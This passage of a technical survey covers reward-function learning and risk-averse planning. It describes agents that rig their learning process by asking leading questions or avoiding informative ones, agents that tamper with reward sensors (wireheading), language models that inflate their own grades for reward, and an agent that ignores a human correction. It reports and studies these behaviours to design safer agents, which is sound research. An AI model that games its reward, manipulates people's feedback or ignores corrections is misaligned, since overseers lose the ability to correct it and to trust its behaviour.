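The first row is the case described earlier. The agent can already predict its mother's answer, but only the visit makes $R_B$ certain. Walking straight to the money would be better for both a doctor and a banker, so by visiting, the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

The second row is worse. Both parents would say "doctor", but their agreement doesn't make the process safe, because the agent can refuse to ask. Its estimate then stays at even odds, under which the money is worth 5. The agent avoids the question because the answer would lower the reward it expects. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the stethoscope.

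In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It averages 5.2 when the parents agree and gets −0.3 by the mother's standard when they disagree, for an overall average of 2.45. This figure depends on counting the mother as right. If the default policy had led to the father instead, the standard agent's behaviour would have been perfect.

These worlds are small enough to solve by hand, and the results are what the theory predicts. But they show that an ordinary learning algorithm learns the faulty behaviour, asking pointless questions or avoiding awkward ones, without being programmed to do so.

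### Learning what would have happened

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general repair. Take any learning process $\rho$, however riggable, and fix a default policy $\pi_0$. Then let each environment settle the reward function that $\rho$ would have produced if the agent had followed $\pi_0$ there:

$$\eta(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, \rho(R \mid h_m)$$

What would have happened under $\pi_0$ is a fact about the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that was written in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward is written there an hour from now, it can write the message itself. But if its goal is the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, writing a message is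 useless, because the message gives no information about what would otherwise have been there.

The agent never observes what would have happened under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to predict this if the reward function comes from stable mechanisms that work the same way whether or not the agent follows that policy. With this approach, nobody needs to tell the agent how people's feedback relates to what they want. But the agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the default is to sit still, and a person tells the agent to stop because it is about to knock over a vase. The agent may ignore them, because they would not have said this if it had sat still.

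The choice of default policy also matters a great deal, as the gridworld showed. Armstrong suggested using the policy of an agent that only learns and doesn't try to maximise anything, but admitted that the challenge was defining such an agent.

An algebraic alternative adds a correction to the reward function after each action so that the expected reward function stays fixed. Suppose one action selects $R$ for certain, while another selects $R$ or $R'$ by a fair coin flip. If the first action is the default, the corrected reward after the second is $\tfrac{3}{2}R - \tfrac{1}{2}R'$ when the coin selects $R$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}R'$ when it selects $R'$. These average to $R$, so the process is now unriggable, but in the first case the agent has an unintended incentive to do badly at $R'$.

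### Learning a hidden reward

The other remedy treats the right reward function as a hidden fact from the start. The agent has a prior over the candidates and a model of how people behave under each of them, and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The best-known design of this kind is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. A person and a robot act together, and both are scored by the person's reward function. Only the person knows this function, so the robot treats the person's actions as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues class this as direct learning, and find that under suitable assumptions the agent's only reason to influence the data people give it is to make the data more informative.

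Everything then depends on $P(\text{data} \mid R)$. The agent never sees $R$, so it can't check this part of its model against experience, and its designers have to supply it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving it from the assumption that people are roughly rational, meaning that they are more likely to take an action the better it serves their goal. People whom the agent has deceived or pressured may not behave this way.

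Suppose a household robot can ask its owner a leading question to which the owner will always reply "cook". If the robot's model accounts for this, the reply is equally likely under both reward functions, so the robot learns nothing from it. But suppose the robot accounts for leading questions when it predicts replies, and then interprets those replies as if "cook" were right nine times in ten. The robot can then predict that asking will move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, so the learning process is riggable.

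*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies a mismatch of this kind. Its agent learns its utility function from a reward signal and can tamper with the sensor that receives the signal. In the paper's chess example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will conclude that the second function is right, so it values this plan at 1.

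Their remedy is to forbid any action after which the rewards the agent predicts would differ from those its beliefs about its utility function imply. After a loss, those beliefs give only a one-third chance of a reward of 1, but a rigged sensor would always report 1, so the agent is not allowed to rig it. The expected estimate after any permitted action equals the current one. Losing is therefore worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, and the agent stays in the neutral position.

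The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The restriction also has the same gap as the chess player's coin. If the two functions were equally likely, a sensor that reversed every reward would satisfy the restriction, since 1 and −1 would still each arrive half the time. Everitt and Hutter tested the restriction on a toy problem with ten utility functions and four sensor settings. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose the setting that reported the highest reward, while the restricted agent mostly kept its sensor intact. The restriction usually ruled out the reversing setting too, but only because the prior was uneven.

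Even with a correct model, an agent has a motive to gather information. To learn its hidden reward function, it may question people more forcefully than they would like, and an uninfluenceable learning process does not prevent this.

### Can feedback from people ever be beyond influence?

Both remedies need a fact that the agent's behaviour doesn't change. *Reward function learning* holds that a process based on human feedback is generally both influenceable and riggable, because people's responses depend on what the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. In one of their examples, an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password, but it indirectly earns reward when the user enters the password correctly, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

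A commenter on the 2018 post disagreed, arguing that the agent's model of people's values should be an ordinary predictor trained on examples that people label, and that the agent should request the most informative labels. On this view, the agent would have no reason to ask leading questions, because an answer it can foresee gives it no information. By the scoring component's own estimates, no series of questions would change any score on average.

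Armstrong replied that this last requirement was his definition of unriggable, and that it was hard to meet. When an AI system asks people what they want, it learns about their preferences, they learn about their own preferences, and they form new ones. He thought these three processes could not be cleanly separated, and that forming new preferences was indispensable because human preferences are so incomplete and contradictory. If he is right, there is often no fact about what people want until the system asks them, as in the environment where the child's parents disagree.

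The commenter has a point about motive. An agent that uses one coherent model both to predict answers and to interpret them can't expect to push its own estimate in a chosen direction, even if the model is wrong. Its questions may still influence people, but it won't choose them for that purpose. Armstrong's point still holds, because an agent that doesn't want to manipulate anyone can still end up with preferences that it helped to create. It also holds for the reversed chess goals, where the averages are correct.

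Armstrong thought a little rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other good qualities, and proposed measuring and controlling it rather than giving up feedback. The 2020 paper likewise calls for compromise processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

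### Trained systems that set their own rewards

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested how readily language models exploit a reward they can influence. The models graded their own answers in both of the conditions compared. In one, the grade determined the reward, and reward rose quickly to nearly its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy stayed low. In the other, the grade had no effect on the reward, and reward and accuracy continued to move together.

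The model's own output is part of the history that determines its reward, so the process is highly riggable. The comparison separates the effect of reward from any general tendency of models to grade their own work generously, because the extra inflation appeared only when higher grades increased the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* also found that a model can inflate its grades while learning the task, so a rise in accuracy wouldn't show that it had stopped inflating them.

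*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar failure in small gridworld agents. These agents had an internal reward for events such as picking up or dropping an object, and some events gave reward only the first time they happened in an episode. When the agents had a free action that reset this reward, they kept using it, collected nearly the highest reward an episode allowed, and stopped learning the task. Agents whose reset did not work stopped using it and became decisive.

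Neither experiment involves a person whose wishes the system is trying to learn. The gridworld agents tampered with a fixed reward and had no candidate rewards to choose between, and the language models influenced a grade they wrote themselves. Both experiments support the claim that systems learn such a shortcut under ordinary training when it is easy and always available. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system would learn to steer a human teacher, who may notice, object, or change the rules.

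## Worst-case, tail-risk and regret objectives

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process may still have to act before it knows its reward function. The value functions so far all handle this by averaging over the candidate reward functions. The drawback, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design*, is that averaging over reward functions when planning is the same as planning with the mean reward function, so the spread of the candidates doesn't affect the plan. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a kind of ground that its designer never considered, and crossing it is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. The mean is 0, so the robot crosses it as readily as ground it knows to be harmless.

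Designers who want a more cautious agent replace the average with the worst case, the mean of the worst outcomes, or regret. But the proof that $V$ is consistent relies on $V$ being an average. An agent that uses one of these objectives may abandon its plan even if its reward function is fixed, it cannot influence what it learns, and it updates by Bayes' rule.

### The worst case

Suppose there are two possible reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The agent will see a signal that names the right one 90% of the time, and then it must act. It can bet on either reward function, for 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or play safe for 6. Before the signal, its plans have these expected values:

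| Plan | If $R_1$ is right | If $R_2$ is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet on whatever the signal names | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| play safe | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| toss a coin and bet on the result | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| always bet on $R_1$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the worst case plans to follow the signal, because that plan has a worst case of 9. If the signal then names $R_1$, $R_2$ is still possible, so betting on $R_1$ has a worst case of 0, tossing a coin has 5, and playing safe has 6. The agent therefore plays safe, and it would do the same if the signal named $R_2$. By its initial standard, this behaviour is worth 6 instead of 9. An agent that starts with even odds on the two reward functions and maximises expected reward keeps to its plan, because it values following the signal at 9 and playing safe at 6 both before and after seeing the signal.

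One way to understand the reversal is to imagine an opponent who chooses the reward function to hurt the agent. Before the signal, the opponent has to choose a reward function, which the signal will then name 90% of the time. When the agent recomputes the worst case after the signal, the opponent can always switch to the reward function that the signal did not name.

The agent has updated correctly. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, note that guarding against every state of the world is equivalent to guarding against every prior. If the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule, and the evidence was possible in every state, it ends up with the same full set of priors. In the example, a signal for $R_1$ raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.9, but it also raises 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.01 to 0.08. The set still contains every probability from 0 to 1, so the agent has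 learned nothing from the signal.

Plans that involve chance can fail in the same way. Without a safe act, the agent's best option after the signal would be to toss a coin between the two bets, which has a worst case of 5. But once the coin has landed, the chosen bet has a worst case of 0, so an agent that recomputed its plan would want to toss again.

### The worst part of the range

A worst-case objective gives a very unlikely reward function as much influence as a likely one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a milder objective from finance, is the mean of the worst outcomes up to a chosen share of the total probability. For example, CVaR at 50% is the mean of the worst half.

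Suppose hypothesis A has probability 50%, and B and C have 25% each. Under A, the agent earns 10 whatever it does. If A is false, the agent can choose a bold act or a safe one.

| Act if A is false | A | B | C | CVaR at the start | CVaR once A is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bold | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| safe | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At the start, the worst half for the bold act consists of a 25% chance of 0 and a 25% chance of 10, for a mean of 5. Once the agent learns that A is false, B and C have probability 50% each, and the worst half contains only the 0. The agent therefore switches from the bold act it had planned to the safe one. The bold act has the higher average both times, by 7.5 to 7 at the start and by 5 to 4 afterwards.

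The agent used the same percentage both times but applied it to different sets of cases. Half of the cases that remain after A fails is only a quarter of the original cases, so the agent has become more cautious even though no one decided that it should. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) calls risk measures static if they ignore the order of events, and warns that optimising one over several periods can lead to inconsistent behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) treats this as a known problem.

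### Regret

Regret compares a plan with what the agent could have earned if it had known the right reward function. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ under $R$. Minimax regret chooses the policy for which the largest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_R \Big[\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)\Big]$$

This objective does not penalise a policy for doing badly under a reward function under which no policy could do well. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) add that if a policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy can outperform it by more than $\delta$, whichever reward function is right.

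The agent's preference in the signal example also reverses under regret. An agent that knew the right reward function would earn 10, so before the signal, following it has a regret of 1 and playing safe has a regret of 4. After the signal, a bet could have a regret of 10, a coin toss has a regret of 5, and playing safe still has a regret of 4, so the agent plays safe.

An agent that minimizes regret can also reverse its ranking of plans without learning anything, because a plan's regret depends on which alternatives the agent compares it with. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) uses this to explain procrastination. A student has two days before an exam that may be easy or hard, and she won't find out which until she takes it. The numbers below fit the paper's conditions.

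| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret on day 1 | On day 2, against the remaining plans | On day 2, against all three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| study both days | 0 | 6 | 5 | no longer possible | no longer possible |
| play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| play both days | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

On day 1 the student plans to play and then study. By day 2 she can no longer study on both days. If she leaves studying on both days out of the regret comparison, playing again has the lower regret, so she plays. If she keeps it in, she studies as planned.

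Halpern and Leung prove that keeping lost opportunities in the comparison prevents preference reversals as long as the agent learns nothing new. If the agent does learn, reversals can still occur. In another version of the example, the student finds out after the first day whether the exam is hard. Beforehand she preferred the plan to study, but whichever answer she gets, she then prefers to play again.

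### Planners for uncertain rewards

Inverse reward design treats the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as its definition. The agent assumes that the designer chose the written version, $\tilde R$, because it led to good behaviour in the environments where the designer tested it:

$$P(\tilde R \mid R) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{the true reward, under } R, \text{ of the behaviour } \tilde R \text{ leads to in testing}\big)$$

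The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at this job. If the tests contained no lava, reward functions that penalise lava fit the evidence as well as ones that don't. The agent samples a set of reward functions from its posterior and looks for a route that does well under the worst of them. It can pick the worst sample once for the whole route or separately at each step.

These versions can lead to very different behaviour. The household robot without levers has to choose a single route and can't find out whether its job is cooking or washing. Doing both chores earns 0.85 under $R_c$ and 0.35 under $R_w$, so the worst case is 0.35. Doing either chore alone has a worst case of −0.05, so a robot that maximises its worst case over the whole route does both. But each chore earns nothing under one of the two reward functions, so a robot that takes the minimum at each step values doing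 both at −0.15. It enters the nearest square and stops, which it values at −0.05.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step version substantially more robust in their tests. They suggest this is because they used a limited number of samples, and the step-by-step version needs only one sample per bad type of ground in which that type is bad, whereas the other version needs one sample in which every bad type is bad at once. The step-by-step version is also consistent if the samples stay fixed, because taking the minimum at each step gives an ordinary reward function.

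"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in gridworlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder tests, the agent saw only 50 numbers that varied with the type of ground. An agent that took the designer's reward function literally often drove into the lava, and the cautious planner did so far less often. The planner did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had never seen lava and sometimes mistook it for the target.

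A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to one candidate reward function doesn't change which plan has the best average across candidates, but it can change which candidate gives a plan its lowest reward. If the designer measures all rewards relative to one action, that action scores 0 under every candidate, and the planner takes it unless another action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average behaviour in training worked best. They also acknowledge that the planner avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. It computes one route for each map, and they don't describe any replanning.

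Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use CVaR instead. Their agent learns from demonstrations, forms a posterior over reward functions, and maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[J_R(\pi)\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}\big[J_R(\pi)\big]$$

The designer can choose any mixture of average performance and caution by setting the weight $\lambda$. A self-driving car should be cautious when it meets a strange object, but a vacuum cleaner need not be when it meets a strange floor pattern.

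In their first test, Brown and colleagues modeled a factory whose machines are expensive to repair. Neglecting the machines has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and computed the CVaR over the worst 1%. The agent never repaired a machine with $\lambda = 1$, but with $\lambda = 0$ it always repaired the oldest ones and repaired some younger ones at random.

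In the second test, the agent saw one demonstration that left unclear how bad the red squares on a map were. When it optimised average reward, it took a shortcut through them. A version that measured performance relative to the demonstrator avoided red entirely at low values of $\lambda$. The version that used total reward still crossed one red square, because some of the 2,000 sampled reward functions penalised ordinary squares heavily too. Both versions outperformed two earlier methods, though Brown and colleagues measured this on the posterior that their own method optimises.

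The method finds its policy by solving one linear program. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous problems with unknown dynamics. If such an agent received more demonstrations partway through a task and solved the problem again, it could drop its plan, as in the three-hypothesis example.

Regan and Boutilier's method recomputes its policy, but only before the agent starts to act. It begins with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It then asks the user questions of the form "Is this reward at least $b$?" and finds the policy with the lowest minimax regret after each answer. The most effective rule for choosing questions picked rewards that were still uncertain and that either the current policy or the best policy for the worst-case reward function would often collect.

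In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this reduced the regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The total width of the bounds was still 67.8% of its initial value, because most of the rewards didn't affect the choice of policy. In a task of allocating computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and the method had asked about only 12% of the combinations. When questions were chosen to improve the worst case instead, it had asked about 68% of them. Changing policy between questions does no harm here, because the agent has not yet carried out any part of the old policy.

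### Keeping to the first plan

The simplest repair is for the agent to be resolute and carry out its first plan. In the example with the signal, a resolute agent gets 9. Lim and Park show that, under suitable conditions, a worst-case or minimax-regret plan also has the best average under some "least favorable" prior, and it remains the best if the agent updates that prior by Bayes' rule. In the example, this prior assigns equal probability to the two reward functions.

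The drawback is that the prior may be one that nobody believes. Lim and Park discuss a trial, taken from the economist Jörg Stoye, in which 550 of 1,000 people did well on one treatment and 99 of 100 did well on another. For each treatment, the minimax-regret rule subtracts half the number of patients from the number of successes. This gives 50 for the first treatment and 49 for the second, so the rule recommends the first, despite success rates of 55% and 99%. Every prior that supports this rule assigns probability 1 to the two rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, while the observed difference is 44. The rule assumes that a fair coin assigned each person to a treatment, which would almost never produce such uneven groups. But Lim and Park find that the rule also conflicts with a standard statistical test fairly often in less extreme cases, especially if success is very common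 or very rare.

A sophisticated agent does not need to commit itself, but it may have to give up the best plan. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes a diner who is allergic either to MSG or to basil. At the start, the plan with the lowest regret, 5, is to go to a Chinese restaurant and order plain rice. Once there, the diner can no longer choose Italian food, and the regret is 2 for stir-fry and 3 for rice, so the diner would order the stir-fry and risk a reaction. A sophisticated diner foresees this and goes to the Italian restaurant instead. In general, a sophisticated agent also has to decide whether to measure regret against plans it knows it won't follow, and there is no agreed answer.

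### Remembering more

Some reversals happen because the agent doesn't keep track of something its objective depends on. After the household robot has cooked, washing still raises its worst-case total from −0.05 to 0.35. But if the robot counts only future rewards, washing has a worst case of −0.10 and stopping has 0, so it stops. With an average objective, ignoring past rewards would do no harm here, because the robot can't influence its reward function. With a worst-case objective, the robot's state has to include the running total under each candidate reward function.

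For CVaR, the agent also has to remember a threshold. Brown and colleagues use a formula that defines CVaR for any kind of distribution. If $G$ is the total reward and $\tau$ is the share of outcomes that count, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(G) = \max_\sigma \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \sigma - G)\big]\Big)$$

Once the agent has found its best plan and that plan's threshold $\sigma$, it can keep $\sigma$ fixed. Each ending then has a fixed score, $\sigma - \max(0, \sigma - G)/\tau$, and the proof for $V$ applies. In the three-hypothesis example, the threshold is 10. After A fails, the bold act scores 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 on average and the safe act scores 10 − 2 × 6 = −2, so the agent takes the bold act, as planned.

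*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a related repair in which the percentage changes as the agent learns. In the example, the percentage would rise from 50% to 100% when A fails, and from then on the agent would maximise the average. Someone who chose CVaR to guard against bad outcomes may not want the agent to stop being cautious as soon as something goes wrong.

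An agent that minimises its maximum regret can keep track of how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what the agent observes, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. After a signal for $R_1$, $R_1$ has weight 1 and $R_2$ has weight 1/9. The largest weighted regret is now about 1.1 for the bet and 4 for the safe act, so the agent bets. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that can randomise would do slightly better by playing safe about a quarter of the time, for a weighted regret of 0.95.

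### Being cautious at every step

Instead of making later choices fit the first plan, a designer can make the first plan fit the later choices. A nested risk measure applies a cautious summary, $\rho$, to one step at a time, working backwards from the end:

$$W(\pi \mid h_n) = \rho\big[\,W(\pi \mid h_{n+1})\,\big]$$

This is the equation for $V$ with $\rho$ in place of the average over the next step. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) cites a proof by Andrzej Ruszczyński that, under certain conditions, every time-consistent risk measure has this form. Designers can therefore start from a one-step risk measure and use it to build one that covers many steps.

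With nested CVaR at 50%, the bold act is worth 10 if A is true and 0 if A is false, so its worst half is 0. The safe act is worth 10 or 4, so its worst half is 4. The agent now plans from the start to play safe, and it does so if A turns out to be false.

The agent is consistent, but its caution compounds with each step. The 0 for the bold act describes the worst quarter of outcomes, though the designer asked for the worst half. If the outcome depended on ten fair coin tosses, and one side were worse at every toss, taking the worst half each time would leave only the worst of the 1,024 possible sequences. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) praises nested measures for their consistency and their Bellman-like equations, which suit reinforcement learning, but notes that it is typically hard to say what they measure.

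A nested worst case or CVaR also guarantees slightly less than $V$ does. Working backwards finds a plan that is best at every history, but another plan may tie with it at the start and do worse later, on a branch to which $\rho$ gives no weight. In the example, a plan that gave up 1 under A and played safe otherwise would still be worth 4 at the start.

For an agent with several priors, the corresponding condition is called rectangularity. The set of priors must include every combination of a belief about which evidence will arrive and the beliefs the agent could hold after each piece of evidence. In the signal example, the set would have to include a prior under which the signal is always wrong. Following the signal would then have a worst case of 0, so the agent would plan from the beginning to ignore the signal and play safe, which would make its plan consistent with its later choice.

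Halpern and Leung explain why such an agent does not contradict Epstein and Le Breton's theorem that a consistent agent must update a single prior by Bayes' rule. The theorem also assumes that the size of the prizes does not affect which of two events an agent would rather bet on, and agents that minimise regret violate this axiom.

Lim and Park propose a compromise in which the agent assigns a probability to each piece of evidence it might see, finds the worst case after each one, and averages these worst cases using the probabilities. Improving the worst case after any likely piece of evidence raises the average, so the plan is consistent. The designer has to supply the probabilities and decide which possibilities to guard against after each piece of evidence.

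The second decision can determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent guards against every reward function in a confidence region, a set chosen to contain the correct one at least a given share of the time. A 90% region can consist of only the reward function that the signal indicates, in which case the agent bets. A 95% region must contain both reward functions, so the agent plays safe. In both cases, the agent does what it planned.

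*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs nested risk measures that make any given policy consistent over time, provided no other policy uniformly beats it. A designer who may choose the risk measure after the policy can therefore make almost any sensible policy consistent.
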